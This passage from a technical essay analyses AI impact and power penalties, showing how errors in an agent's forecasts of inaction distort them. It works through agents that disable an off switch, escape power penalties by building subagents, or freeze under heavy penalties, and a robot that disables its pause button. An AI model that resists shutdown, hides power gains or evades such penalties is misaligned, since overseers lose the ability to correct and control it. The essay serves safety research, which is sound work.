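where V(s) is the value of the state and Adv(s, a), the advantage, is what the choice of action adds. In the difference Q(s, a) − Q(s, noop), both the state value and the average drop out, leaving Adv(s, a) − Adv(s, noop). Any error in V(s) therefore disappears from the penalty. An error about the noop alone, such as the belief that the belt stops when the agent does nothing, remains in Adv(s, noop) and enters at full size.

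Another way to share errors is to start from what actually happened. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) predicts the results of actions not taken in order to train agents faster. It doesn't discuss impact penalties, but they need the same kind of prediction. In one of the paper's methods, the model uses the observed next state to infer the chance events that would have produced it, then predicts the result of a different action with the same chance events. The paper proves that this prediction can be exact even if the model is wrong about how likely those events are, because the mistake enters both steps and cancels.

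Mistakes about what actions do don't cancel in this way. Suppose the model's predictions, given the right chance events, are off by at most ε, and the backward step reproduces the observed state to within δ. The predicted counterfactual is then off by at most

(1 + Λ) · ε + Λ · δ

where Λ (lambda) limits how much more strongly a change in the chance events can affect the outcome of one action than that of another. With Λ = 1, the bound is 2ε + δ. The method also helped in practice when Kim and colleagues tried it on Chrome's dinosaur game, where obstacles appear regardless of what the player does. When the model imagined a different action, the obstacles in its image differed from the real ones by 2.34 on a pixel measure, compared with 9.57 for an ordinary world model. An impact penalty based on the ordinary model could charge the agent for obstacles it had not affected.

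Proportional errors can cancel too. In their gridworlds, Turner and colleagues divided the summed differences by Σ_r Q_r(s, noop), the total value of doing nothing. If the agent overestimates every value by 20%, the difference and the divisor both grow by 20% and the penalty stays correct. An action that ends the episode leaves no auxiliary value, so its scaled penalty is exactly 1 however badly the agent estimates the value of doing nothing.

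The same division magnifies errors when doing nothing is worth little. Suppose a harmless action and the noop are both worth 0.5, but the agent estimates the noop's value at 0.1. The scaled penalty is then 0.4/0.1 = 4 instead of 0. If both were worth 10, the same error of −0.4 would give a penalty of about 0.04. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues divided by the number of auxiliary rewards instead, which avoids this magnification but loses the protection against proportional errors.

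### A tax on acting

For one action the errors always cancel completely. Under the stepwise baseline, the learned penalty for doing nothing is

Σ_r |Q_r(s, noop) − Q_r(s, noop)| = 0

whatever the errors in Q_r. Turner and colleagues count the zero penalty as an advantage of the stepwise baseline, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* gives the same reason for adopting it. With correct predictions it is an advantage, since an agent that does nothing has no impact to pay for. With noisy predictions, every other action carries an average cost of 0.80β even if it is harmless, and the noop alone is exempt. The noise works as a tax on acting.

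Doing nothing is exempt from the penalty only when the same estimate is used on both sides of the comparison. If a design compares the state the agent observes with a predicted noop state, an agent that does nothing is still penalized for any error in the prediction. The same is true of the full inaction baseline, because the observed world can differ from the predicted one even if the agent has never acted.

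Prediction errors add to the average penalty at each step, which biases the agent toward short routes. Suppose the agent can reach its goal in one step that causes a loss of 1, or in two harmless steps. With correct predictions, the penalty is β for the shortcut and zero for the detour. With errors of standard deviation 1, the average penalty under the absolute rule is 1.17β for the shortcut and 1.60β for the detour. The agent now has an incentive to cause the damage, and a larger β strengthens it. Under the losses-only rule, the average penalty is still lower for the detour, at 0.80β against 1.08β, but it would be higher than the shortcut's if the detour took three steps.

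### Choosing the weight

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which should reduce the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. They imagine designers lowering the weight a million times while the AI does nothing, then lowering it once more, skipping the safe range and making the AI dangerous. Lindner and colleagues make the same objection to any search with a fixed step size.

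Noisy predictions make such a jump more likely because they narrow the safe range of β from both ends. Suppose a task earns 10 points and takes 20 harmless actions. The agent can earn another 0.2 points by replacing one of them with an action that causes a loss of 1. With a correct penalty, harmless actions incur no penalty, and any β above 0.2 makes the agent do the task without causing the damage.

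With errors of standard deviation 1 and the absolute rule, the 20 harmless actions incur a total penalty of about 16β, so the agent does nothing unless β is below 0.63. The damage adds only 0.37β to the penalty, so it is worth doing unless β is above 0.54. Only weights between 0.54 and 0.63 lead the agent to take the harmless actions without doing the damage. Designers who start at 1 and halve the weight would skip this range, and the agent would go from doing nothing to doing the damage. The grid that Krakovna and colleagues searched would also miss the range, because it has 0.3 and 1 as neighbouring values. If the damage earned 0.25 points instead of 0.2, no weight would allow the harmless actions and prevent the damage.

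The losses-only rule has a wider safe range in this example, from 0.29 to 1.25, but it ignores gains, including gains in the agent's own power.

Lindner and colleagues describe a similar dilemma in environments where small actions have large, chaotic effects. Either the agent does nothing, or the penalty is too weak to prevent harm. The calculation above shows that prediction errors can produce the same dilemma even in an environment without chaotic effects.

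In the SafeLife experiments, agents became more cautious with a final penalty weight of 0.5 instead of the usual 0.1, and at higher weights they stopped moving entirely. Turner and colleagues raised the weight gradually during training because an agent that meets a heavy penalty too early may avoid it by doing nothing. The experiments don't show what caused the freezing. Errors in the learned values could contribute, but so could real effects, since almost any movement changes how well the agent can collect an auxiliary reward.

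An agent that freezes usually does little harm by itself, but the way designers respond can be dangerous. If they test the agent where its model is accurate and deploy it where the model is poor, it may freeze, and the obvious remedy is to lower β. Lowering β gets the agent moving again, but it also weakens the penalty for real damage.

Designers could instead reduce the penalty for every action except the noop by the amount that noise adds on average. In the example, subtracting 0.80 would bring the average penalty for harmless actions to zero, and any β above 0.54 would then be safe. But the designers would have to know how large the errors are in each state. Where the errors are smaller than they assumed, the subtraction would reward the agent for acting even when it had nothing useful to do.

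## How a wrong baseline distorts measured power

A power penalty penalizes an agent for abilities it would not have had if it had done nothing, so the size of the penalty depends on what the agent predicts it would have had. Suppose an agent would have 3 units of computing capacity if it did nothing, and has 9 after acting. Its true gain is 6 units. If it predicts that it would have had 8 units without acting, it is penalized for a gain of only 1 unit, and the other 5 go unpenalized.

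In the notation used for side effects, V is what the agent has after acting, B is the true baseline and b is the baseline error. The power penalty is then

max(V − B − b, 0)

with V = 9, B = 3 and b = 5. The sign of the error matters here in the opposite way from a losses-only penalty, where a negative b hides damage. An agent that is too optimistic about inaction pays too much for its damage and too little for its power. Designers who made an agent's forecasts of inaction rosier, to be sure of catching damage, would loosen the power penalty by the same amount.

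The next table shows what the agent pays for different final holdings. Its last column uses the absolute rule.

| Units held after acting | Gains only, correct baseline of 3 | Gains only, predicted baseline of 8 | All changes, predicted baseline of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

The mistaken agent can take 5 units without penalty under the gains-only rule. The absolute rule gives it a reason to take them, because it receives a penalty of 5 for staying where it was. The method of Turner and colleagues avoids this for an agent that does nothing at all, since the noop always has a penalty of zero. Above 8 units, each further unit adds the correct penalty.

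A stepwise baseline renews the allowance for unpenalized gains at every step. One-step forecasts should be more accurate than long ones, but if the model overstates the result of each noop by half a unit, the agent can gain half a unit per step without penalty, or 50 units in 100 steps. Each step's baseline starts from what the agent already holds, so the penalty never counts earlier gains.

In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) distinguish the control an agent believes it has from the control its environment allows. A power penalty computed with the agent's own model can only measure the control the agent believes it has.

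### The off switch

Suppose people are about to switch the agent off. Its attainable utility is 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it doesn't. If inaction is certain to lead to shutdown, the baseline is 0 and the penalty for disabling the switch is 10. If the agent's model predicts shutdown with a probability of only 0.2, the baseline is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the penalty is 2. In general, the penalty is 10q, where q is the predicted probability of shutdown.

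A low q doesn't by itself make the agent disable the switch, because it lowers the expected gain from doing so as well as the penalty. If the unfinished task is worth 5 points and β is 1, an agent that is sure of shutdown gains 5 points by disabling the switch and incurs a penalty of 10. An agent that puts the chance of shutdown at 0.2 gains 1 point on average and incurs a penalty of 2. The agent leaves the switch alone in both cases, since q multiplies both the gain and the penalty.

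This protection fails when the agent has some other reason to disable the switch. Suppose the switch stands in a doorway, and going through it saves time worth 3 points. With q = 1, going through gains the agent 8 points but incurs a penalty of 10, so it goes round. With q = 0.2, the gain is 4 and the penalty is 2, so it goes through and disables the switch on the way. The decision changes at q = 0.6. A wrong forecast has removed most of the penalty for disabling the switch, even though the agent may have no interest in its own survival beyond the task.

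The protection also fails if the penalty and the plan rely on different forecasts. In the SafeLife experiments, for example, a frozen network supplied the penalty while another network learned the task. If the planner has learned that shutdown is certain but the penalty model still gives it a probability of 0.2, the agent gains 5 points by disabling the switch and loses 2 to the penalty. Using one model for both is safer in this respect, but it doesn't solve the doorway case.

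### The off-switch experiments

Turner and colleagues built a gridworld in which the episode ends unless the agent disables an off switch within its first two steps. An indicator turns yellow one step before shutdown and red at shutdown. The agent can't reach its goal in time without disabling the switch, so the best result is that it lets people stop it and leaves the task undone. Krakovna and colleagues later tested their own penalties in the same gridworld.

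| Penalty | Baseline | Turner and colleagues | Krakovna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, all changes | Stepwise, with rollouts | Left switch alone | No result |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Stepwise, with rollouts | Disabled it | No result |
| Attainable utility, all changes | Inaction | Left switch alone | Left switch alone |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Inaction | No result | Disabled it |
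| Relative reachability, all changes | Inaction | No result | Left switch alone |
| Relative reachability, losses only | Inaction | Disabled it | Disabled it |
| Attainable utility, all changes | Starting state | Disabled it | Left switch alone |

With either inaction baseline, the losses-only penalties failed and the absolute ones worked, because escaping shutdown counts as a gain. Neither study tested a penalty on gains alone, but by its formula, such a penalty would treat escaping shutdown exactly as the absolute penalty does.

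Results for the starting-state baseline differ between the studies. Krakovna and colleagues think their agents left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible. In Turner and colleagues' study, the agent with this baseline left the switch alone only when the penalty weight was above 1. At such weights, agents also stop trying to reach the goal, so they have no reason to disable the switch. Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weight for each penalty, whereas Turner and colleagues used a weight of 0.67 and a different scaling. This could explain the different results, though nobody seems to have checked.

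The model-free agent disabled the switch because it compared values after a single step. One step after a noop it could still disable the switch, so its value of doing nothing included the option of resisting shutdown a moment later. Turner and colleagues work through an example with an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent is on. They calculate that disabling the switch has a penalty of 1 under the single-step comparison and 1/(1 − γ) when compared with actual shutdown. With their usual γ of 0.996, the penalty is 1 instead of 250. The single-step comparison overstates the baseline, as the agent that expected 8 units did, but here even a perfect model would give the same answer because the fault is in the formula. Rollouts correct this by keeping the imagined agent idle until shutdown has happened.

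The way a simulation represents shutdown also matters. Krakovna and colleagues report that the contrast between losses-only and absolute penalties doesn't hold in another off-switch world, where interruption leaves the agent stuck in place and the episode continues. An agent's world model would also have to represent shutdown somehow, which suggests that the penalty could depend on that representation.

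In all these runs with an inaction baseline, a perfect model predicted that doing nothing would certainly lead to shutdown. The experiments compare penalty rules at q = 1, so they don't show what an agent does when it wrongly expects people to leave it running. This would be easy to test by giving the planner a false q and adding a reward for passing through the switch, as in the doorway example.

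### Beliefs about people in the baseline

The switch works like a timer in the gridworld, but outside it people decide whether to switch a machine off, so q becomes a forecast of what they would do. Much of the rest of the baseline is made up of similar forecasts.

One of them is whether people would try to start the agent again, as Armstrong and Levinstein expect engineers to do after a failed start. If they would, a penalty that compares the agent's power with a world in which the AI never came on can understate how much power it gained. For example, if a retry would succeed nine times in ten, an agent with an attainable utility of 10 has a baseline of 9, so being switched on seems to have given it only 1 unit of power.

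A restart after shutdown has the same effect. Suppose people would always switch the agent back on after ten steps, and γ is 0.99. The attainable utility of an agent that accepts shutdown is then 10 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 9, so the penalty for disabling the switch is about 1 instead of 10. This forecast may be accurate, but people often switch a machine off to change it, and the agent that comes back may have different goals. Attainable utility doesn't reflect that change, because it measures how well the agent could do for a given reward if it tried, regardless of its actual goals. The penalty therefore becomes small when people need to correct the agent, which is when Turner and colleagues most want it to be large.

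The baseline also depends on who would do the task if the agent stayed idle. Suppose the agent has a budget of 3 units, and its colleagues would respond to its idleness by doing the task themselves and taking back 2 of them. The true baseline is then 1. If the model predicts that the colleagues would wait for the agent, it sets the baseline at 3, and the agent can keep its whole budget, or replace whatever it loses, without penalty. If the model instead predicts that people would have granted the agent more access as a matter of course, the agent can take that access without penalty too. This second error is probably the most natural way to arrive at a prediction of 8 units when the true baseline is 3.

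When the penalty uses rollouts, forecasts of people's behavior also affect the predicted outcome of the agent's action. Suppose the agent takes 9 units, and its model predicts that staff will soon notice and reclaim 6. The rollout ends with 3 units, the same as the true baseline, so the penalty at that point is zero. If the staff never notice, the agent keeps all 9. Overestimating human vigilance thus hides gains even when the baseline is correct.

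It can also be unclear how much of an effect to attribute to the agent when the effect depends on other people's decisions. Suppose the agent asks a colleague for a password and he hands it over. He wouldn't have done so unasked, so a plain comparison with inaction counts the new access in full. The scheme described earlier for dividing responsibility, which simulates an agent that stops partway through its plan, seems fair when someone else chooses to break a vase. Applied to power, it might attribute part of the gain to the colleague's choice and put only a small penalty on gaining access through persuasion.

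### Power handed to another system

Even an agent that forecasts its baseline perfectly can evade some power penalties by building a subagent, another system that pursues the same task reward, and letting it hold the power. This is Armstrong's subagent objection. Suppose the agent correctly predicts a baseline of 3 units of power, and it still holds 3 after building a subagent that holds 9. If the penalty measures only what the agent itself can do, and the agent can't direct the subagent, the measured gain is 0.

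*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* distinguishes two ways this can happen. Under a stepwise baseline without rollouts, the agent builds the subagent and then does nothing. Its action is now the same as the noop, so in a deterministic world the actual state and the baseline are identical. Every deviation measure therefore gives zero, even one made of billions of facts about the world, like the one Armstrong and Levinstein proposed. The subagent can then maximize the reward freely, as long as the agent always remains able to do nothing.

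Under the full inaction baseline, whether an agent can avoid the penalty by building a subagent depends on whether the measure is indexical, meaning that it refers to the agent's own abilities. A measure based on a list of facts about the world is not indexical. It counts a change in the Shanghai stock exchange regardless of which machine caused it, so building a subagent doesn't help the agent avoid the penalty. Attainable utility and the power penalties derived from it are indexical, so the agent can still avoid the penalty this way.

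A reply to the post argues that its stepwise case is the old problem of delayed effects, which inaction rollouts are meant to solve. If the subagent changes the world while the agent is idle, the rollout after the subagent's creation will differ from the rollout without it. Designers could choose auxiliary rewards that a subagent would be bound to affect, such as a reward for being in any state except the one before its creation. They wouldn't need a general definition of a subagent, which another participant in the discussion suspects is impossible.

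The counterargument is that some penalty may not be enough to deter the agent from creating a subagent, because the agent is penalized only once, at creation. Since a subagent can control its effects on the auxiliary rewards very finely, building one might incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the task. A subagent can also reduce the agent's total penalty on a winding road. Rollouts from each new position end in a crash, so a stepwise penalty applies to every turn of the wheel if the agent steers. If a subagent steers, the agent is penalized only for creating it.

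Rollouts also change what the penalty restricts, because they capture what the subagent would do but may miss what it is able to do. In the example, pressing a red button earns the auxiliary reward, and the power to teleport would make the button easier to reach. The penalty stops the agent from both pressing the button and acquiring the power, but it stops the subagent only from pressing the button. A subagent could therefore accumulate a great deal of unused power before any rollout showed a difference, which is a serious gap in a penalty meant to limit power.

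The subagent objection is separate from baseline error, and fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. Even with a perfect simulator, an indexical penalty would omit the subagent's 9 units, and a penalty that counted them would still need a correct forecast of what would have happened without them. The two problems are linked when the penalty uses rollouts, because rollouts account for a subagent only if the model predicts its behaviour well. If the model underestimates what the subagent will do, the penalty for building it will be too small.

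### Measuring human power on the agent's model

One response is to measure people's power instead of the agent's. If a subagent takes control of something people rely on, those people lose power no matter which machine gains it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI system whose main objective is to increase human power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises the theory.

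The robot doesn't try to find out what anyone actually wants. It considers a wide range of goals that a person might have, each of them a set of states the person might like the world to be in. For each goal, the world model and a model of human behaviour give C, the discounted probability that the person would achieve it. In the 2026 version the person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals, and ζ (zeta) is above 1 so that reliable options count for more than gambles. Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of eight goals has 3 bits. The robot then combines these figures across people and over time, giving the most weight to those with the least power.

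Under this objective, the robot compares the predicted results of all its available actions with one another rather than with a fixed noop, so errors about human behaviour can affect all of those predictions. Designers would reintroduce a baseline if they used the measure as a limit, for instance by requiring that human power never fall below its starting level. Heitzig and Potham mention this option but warn that the requirement might be impossible to satisfy.

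Measuring human power doesn't stop the robot from gaining power, as long as people don't lose any. In one example, the robot does research and shares its findings, some of which only it can understand. Everyone's power goes up, and the robot's may go up the most.

A wrong model of human behaviour can make people seem more powerful than they are. The 2026 paper has a formula for how many options the robot should offer to someone who chooses imperfectly:

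k ≈ (e^β_h − 1)/(ζ − 1)

where β_h measures how reliably the person picks the option that suits their goal. With ζ = 2, someone with a β_h of 2 should get about 6 options. If the robot believes β_h is 3, it offers 19. Leaving discounting aside, it calculates that the person now has 2.4 bits of power. In fact the person picks the right option only 29% of the time and has 0.7 bits, compared with 1.1 bits from the shorter menu. The robot has reduced the person's power while its own measure shows a large increase.

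Overrating people also makes the robot obey too readily. In another of the paper's examples, a person orders one of two irreversible actions and sometimes gives the wrong order. With an error rate of 10% and a human discount factor of 0.99, the robot does best by asking for one confirmation before it acts, which reduces the share of wrong actions to about 1% in the model. If the robot wrongly believes the error rate is 1%, it acts on the first order and takes the wrong action 10% of the time.

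Forecasts of human behaviour also affect whether an agent leaves its off switch working. The paper describes a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings it disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to pause or destroy it too often, or thinks that they depend on it too heavily. This robot is therefore more likely to disable the pause button if it overestimates how often people would use it, whereas the agent in the attainable-utility example was penalised too little for disabling the switch because it underestimated the chance of shutdown.

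The robot estimates how much people depend on it by comparing what they can achieve with its help to a counterfactual in which they don't have it. If it underestimates what people can do themselves, it will overestimate both its usefulness and the harm of being paused. This resembles the mistake of the agent whose model predicts that its colleagues will wait for it, but here the mistake gives the robot a reason to keep itself running for people's sake.

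Some inaccuracy in the human model is deliberate. The 2025 version assumes that people plan for the worst action the robot has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage the robot to make commitments that people can plan around, not for realism. The rest of the human model is meant to describe accurately how often people act from habit, what those habits are, how rational they are otherwise, and what they expect of each other.

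The same paper tests the method in a small gridworld with one person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing which square the person wanted to reach. The runs differed in random seeds, so they show that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but not how the robot would act if it were wrong about the person.

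Heitzig and Potham warn in both papers that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models, particularly of human behaviour, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach. Their own safeguard is to have the robot favour higher-rated actions without always choosing the highest-rated one. In the 2026 version, the probability of an action is proportional to 2 raised to the power β_r·Q, where Q is the action's predicted value in bits and β_r sets how strongly the robot favours high values. This helps with small errors, but with β_r at 5, the robot is 32 times as likely to choose an action that its model wrongly rates one bit better than an equally good alternative. The mistaken menu of 19 options was overrated by 1.7 bits.

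## Why learned models predict inaction poorly

An agent's world model can accurately predict the results of the agent's usual actions and still be wrong about what happens when it does nothing. The agent may have little experience of inaction, and small errors can build up over a long prediction. The situations in which the agent did nothing may also have differed from those in which it acted.

### Too little experience of doing nothing

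An agent that learns to complete tasks rarely does nothing. Suppose it has five actions, including a noop. During training it picks an action at random 10% of the time and otherwise takes the one it rates highest, which is never the noop. Noops then make up 2% of its actions, or about 20,000 in a million steps. That may be enough to learn what a single noop does. But the chance that a run of five noops starts at any given step is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion, so the million steps probably contain no such run.

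A model that predicts one step at a time can chain steps together without having seen whole runs, but it needs data from the states that inaction leads to. A cleaning robot that works every day never sees a kitchen that nobody has cleaned for a month, so it has no data on what happens next in one. The full inaction baseline consists largely of states like this. The stepwise baseline needs fewer of them because it starts from the state the agent has reached.

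In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that a model has to extrapolate when its dataset contains many observations of a scene but few outcomes of any given action there. They also cite work in which models' estimates of their own uncertainty were unreliable enough to impair performance. An agent therefore can't rely on its own confidence to identify where its forecasts of inaction are poor.

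Some video models, which generate the footage a camera would record after a given command, fail even a simple test of inaction. In *Action Forcing*, Sundar, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave several of these models 32 scenes filmed by small rovers and commanded the camera to stay still for six seconds. The camera moved in 75% of the runs with Astra, 44% with Yume and 22% with WorldCam. Each model takes commands in its own format, so translating the command may have caused some of the movement. An impact penalty would also require more than this test measures, because a model that keeps the camera still may mispredict what pedestrians do.

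Sundar and colleagues built a model that learned to stay still consistently. They represented commands as numbers on a scale where zero means no motion and opposite signs mean opposite directions. The model also learned to reverse, even though reversing was less than 1% of its training data. A well-chosen representation of actions can apparently make up for some missing data.

A more controlled experiment varied the training data and kept the rest of the model fixed. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, trained three versions of a model's dynamics predictor for simulated robot tasks, each on 100,000 interactions. One version learned from a uniform grid of positions, another from expert demonstrations, and the third from demonstrations with random noise added to every action. The researchers then changed an action slightly and measured

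AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

where Δ is the true difference between the outcomes with and without the change, and Δ̂ is the difference the model predicts. A score of 0 is perfect.

The two versions trained on demonstrations predicted states about equally well, but the one with added noise was more accurate on the differences, by about 16% in the cube-pushing task and about 48% in the peg-insertion task. An impact penalty also depends on a difference between two outcomes, so a model could pass an ordinary accuracy test and still give bad penalties. The version trained on grid data did worst on both measures, which suggests that covering many positions isn't enough if few of them matter to the task. These are early results from two tasks, and the changes to the actions were small, whereas doing nothing can be very different from what an agent was about to do.

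### Whether competence guarantees a good model

One might expect an agent that succeeds at a wide range of tasks to have a good model of everything, inaction included. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove a theorem that seems to support this. It concerns an agent that can pursue any goal made up of at most n sub-goals in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's choices alone then determine an estimate of every transition probability P in its environment, with an error of at most

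√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent something like a series of bets. Suppose someone wants to know how often a vase falls when the agent stands next to it and does nothing. They ask the agent to stand there and do nothing many times, and to bring about either at most k falls or more than k falls. The agent must commit to one of these results with its first action. A competent agent chooses the likelier one, so the person can work out the probability from the value of k at which the agent's choice switches.

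The theorem holds for every action, including the noop, but its guarantee about the noop comes from goals that involve the noop. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) explains that the proof estimates what an action does in a state by using goals that require the agent to take that action in that state repeatedly. Designers rarely train or test an agent on such goals for the noop. For example, two worlds might differ only in what happens when a delivery robot stands idle. If idling never helps with a delivery, the same behaviour is best in both worlds, and the robot can deliver perfectly without knowing which one it is in.

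Even an agent that meets all the theorem's conditions may not know about rare events. Suppose the vase has a 1% chance of falling at each step of inaction, the agent can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, and δ is 0.1. The formula then allows an error of about 0.015, which is larger than the true probability of 0.01, so an agent could satisfy the theorem and still give the vase no chance of falling. Over 100 steps of inaction, the vase would have a 63% chance of falling.

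The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. That excludes permanent damage, which most side-effect penalties are meant to prevent. If a broken vase stays broken, nobody can repeat the bet. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to worlds they see only in part, but keeps this assumption.

Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But the agents had learned from data collected by a random policy, which tries every action, so the experiment didn't test what happens when one action is rare in the data. Richens and colleagues also point out that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not how the agent uses it. An impact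 penalty may take its baseline from a separate predictor, whose accuracy the theorem doesn't guarantee.

Richens and Everitt proved an earlier theorem about agents that keep performing well when someone changes the mechanisms around them. They showed that such an agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of whatever affects its score. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that this result assumes the agent's decision doesn't change the environment that helps determine the score. An impact penalty would have nothing to measure in that setting.

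### Errors that build up over time

When a model predicts several steps ahead, each predicted state becomes the starting point for the next prediction, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of getting the next state wrong at each step. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. The predicted final state may be wrong less often than that, since some mistakes stop mattering after a while.

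This affects the full inaction baseline most, because it requires predicting the whole history since the agent started. Its limit is 0.63 by step 100 and keeps rising. A stepwise baseline without rollouts requires predicting only one step, so its limit stays at 0.01. With rollouts of ten further steps, the limit is about 0.10 and doesn't grow as the agent keeps running, because each comparison starts from a state the agent has observed.

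Suppose the belt moves at every step and a vase will break after the belt's fifth move. The model gives the belt only a 0.9 chance of moving at each step when the agent does nothing, so it predicts a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, that the vase will have broken by step 5. The true probability is 1. Let V be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken. An agent that walks past without touching the vase should receive no penalty for its breaking. The table shows the penalty it receives instead under a losses-only rule, before multiplying by β.

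| Baseline | Mistaken penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0.41 at step 5, 0.11 at step 6, 0.03 at step 7, then almost nothing | 0.56 |
| Stepwise, without rollouts | 0.10 at step 5 | 0.10 |
| Stepwise, with rollouts to step 5 | 0.07 at step 1, rising to 0.10 at step 5 | 0.41 |

Without rollouts, the stepwise baseline has the smallest error because the agent observes where the vase is before each prediction. Rollouts also keep each error small, but the agent is penalized for one at every step. It observes that the belt has moved, while its model predicts a 0.1 chance that the belt would have stayed still after a noop, so walking seems to bring the breakage slightly closer. If the penalty instead compared a prediction for walking with a prediction for the noop, and both gave the belt a 0.9 chance of moving, the errors would cancel and the penalty would be zero.

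Shorter rollouts would reduce these errors, but a five-step rollout can't show that a vase ten steps from the end of the belt will break.

An average error rate also shows little about which mistakes matter. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that scored a perfect 21 in one version of the video game Pong but 15 in another, where the screen went black at 15 of the roughly 1,750 steps. They replaced the faulty steps with correct ones in different combinations and found that only two of the 15 blackouts caused the loss, which came more than 50 steps later. They altered a simulator by hand instead of training a world model, so the study doesn't show how often learned models make such mistakes. It does show that a model could predict inaction correctly at 99% of steps and still miss the one step that decides whether the vase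 breaks.

The method could in principle find the steps that make an inaction baseline inaccurate. But it would need to compare the prediction with what would actually happen if the agent did nothing, which is known only in a simulator or when the agent has stayed idle.

### Logs that mislead

More data doesn't always improve a model's predictions about inaction. Suppose an alarm rings half the time, and the agent acts whenever it rings. If the agent did nothing while the alarm was ringing, damage would follow in 40% of cases. When the alarm is silent, damage never follows. The model has no data about the alarm and learns only from logs of what the agent did and what followed. Every noop in the logs happened while the alarm was silent, so the model estimates that damage follows 0% of noops. If the agent always did nothing, damage would follow in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of cases. Adding a million more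 log entries from the same agent would leave the model's estimate at 0%.

This problem is called confounding: something the model can't see affects both what the agent does and what happens next. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) states the condition for avoiding it. Predicting from logs what follows an action gives the same answer as making the agent take that action only if the logged action carries no information about the world beyond the recorded history. In the usual notation,

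P(damage | noop) = 0, but P(damage | do(noop)) = 0.2

where do(noop) means that someone sets the action to the noop, whatever the agent would have chosen.

Confounding can cause an agent to be penalized for useful actions. Suppose the agent's response to the alarm lowers the chance of damage from 40% to 10%. The agent appears to have raised the chance from 0% to 10% when compared with the logs, so a losses-only rule penalizes it. Confounding can also make the penalty too lenient. If the agent does nothing when the alarm rings and acts only in quiet times, damage follows 40% of its noops in the logs, twice the true average. The agent could then cause considerable damage without exceeding the baseline.

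Adding the alarm to the model's inputs would remove the confounding, but the model would still be missing data. The first agent's logs contain no case in which the alarm rang and the agent did nothing, so the model would have to extrapolate to predict the result.

Even the correct average of 20% can be the wrong baseline for a particular occasion. The right baseline is 40% when the alarm rings and 0% when it is silent. If the agent acts while the alarm is silent and creates a 10% chance of damage, a baseline of 20% makes the action appear to have reduced the risk. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* draws the same distinction. A prediction from the history alone averages over all the situations that fit the history, whereas a counterfactual also uses what actually happened this time to work out which situation it was.

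*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that ordinary records of what happened can't by themselves teach a model to do this, however much data there is. The paper considers hidden disturbances such as a current that pushes a boat, and offers an approximation for short steps:

s′ₜ₊₁ ≈ sₜ₊₁ + f(sₜ, noop) − f(sₜ, aₜ)

where f is the model's prediction of the next state. Suppose the model predicts that the engine will move the boat 2 metres and that an idle boat will stay still. The boat actually moves 5 metres. The estimate for an idle boat is then 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 metres, the distance the current would have carried it.

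On four simulators, the model explained between 38% and 46% of the variation in counterfactual outcomes before this correction and between 86% and 96% after it, with no retraining. The paper notes that the method fails at discontinuities, and a breaking vase is one. The correction also relies on the model's estimate of the action's effect. If the agent had always used its engine against the current, for example, the engine would look weaker in the logs than it is, and the estimate for the idle boat would also be wrong.

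### What accuracy scores miss

A model can produce convincing predictions and still fail to distinguish the results of different actions. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) calls this counterfactual collapse. In one of its simulated tasks, a robot pushes an object that may be hidden behind a screen. A push that hits the object can look the same on camera as one that misses, so training a model to predict images does little to teach it the difference.

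Zhou and Zhang measured collapse by taking pairs of action sequences from the same starting point and checking whether the model's internal representations of the two futures were further apart when the real outcomes differed. On their scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Five standard kinds of world model scored between 0.58 and 0.71 on the pushing task and a maze with corridors that look alike. A model they trained explicitly to separate different outcomes scored 0.84 and 0.86. It also completed 74.6% of pushing tasks, against 65.1% for the best standard model, and 78.9% of maze tasks, against 67.3%.

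In a third task, a long series of kitchen jobs, they counted how often a failure came from choosing a plan that the model wrongly rated highly. The share was 18.4% for the best standard model and 9.7% for theirs. Their training relied on the simulator's record of hidden outcomes, which is hard to obtain outside a simulator, and the study didn't test the noop separately. If a model represents the futures after a push and after a noop as nearly the same, an impact penalty computed from those representations will be close to zero, whatever the push did to the hidden object.

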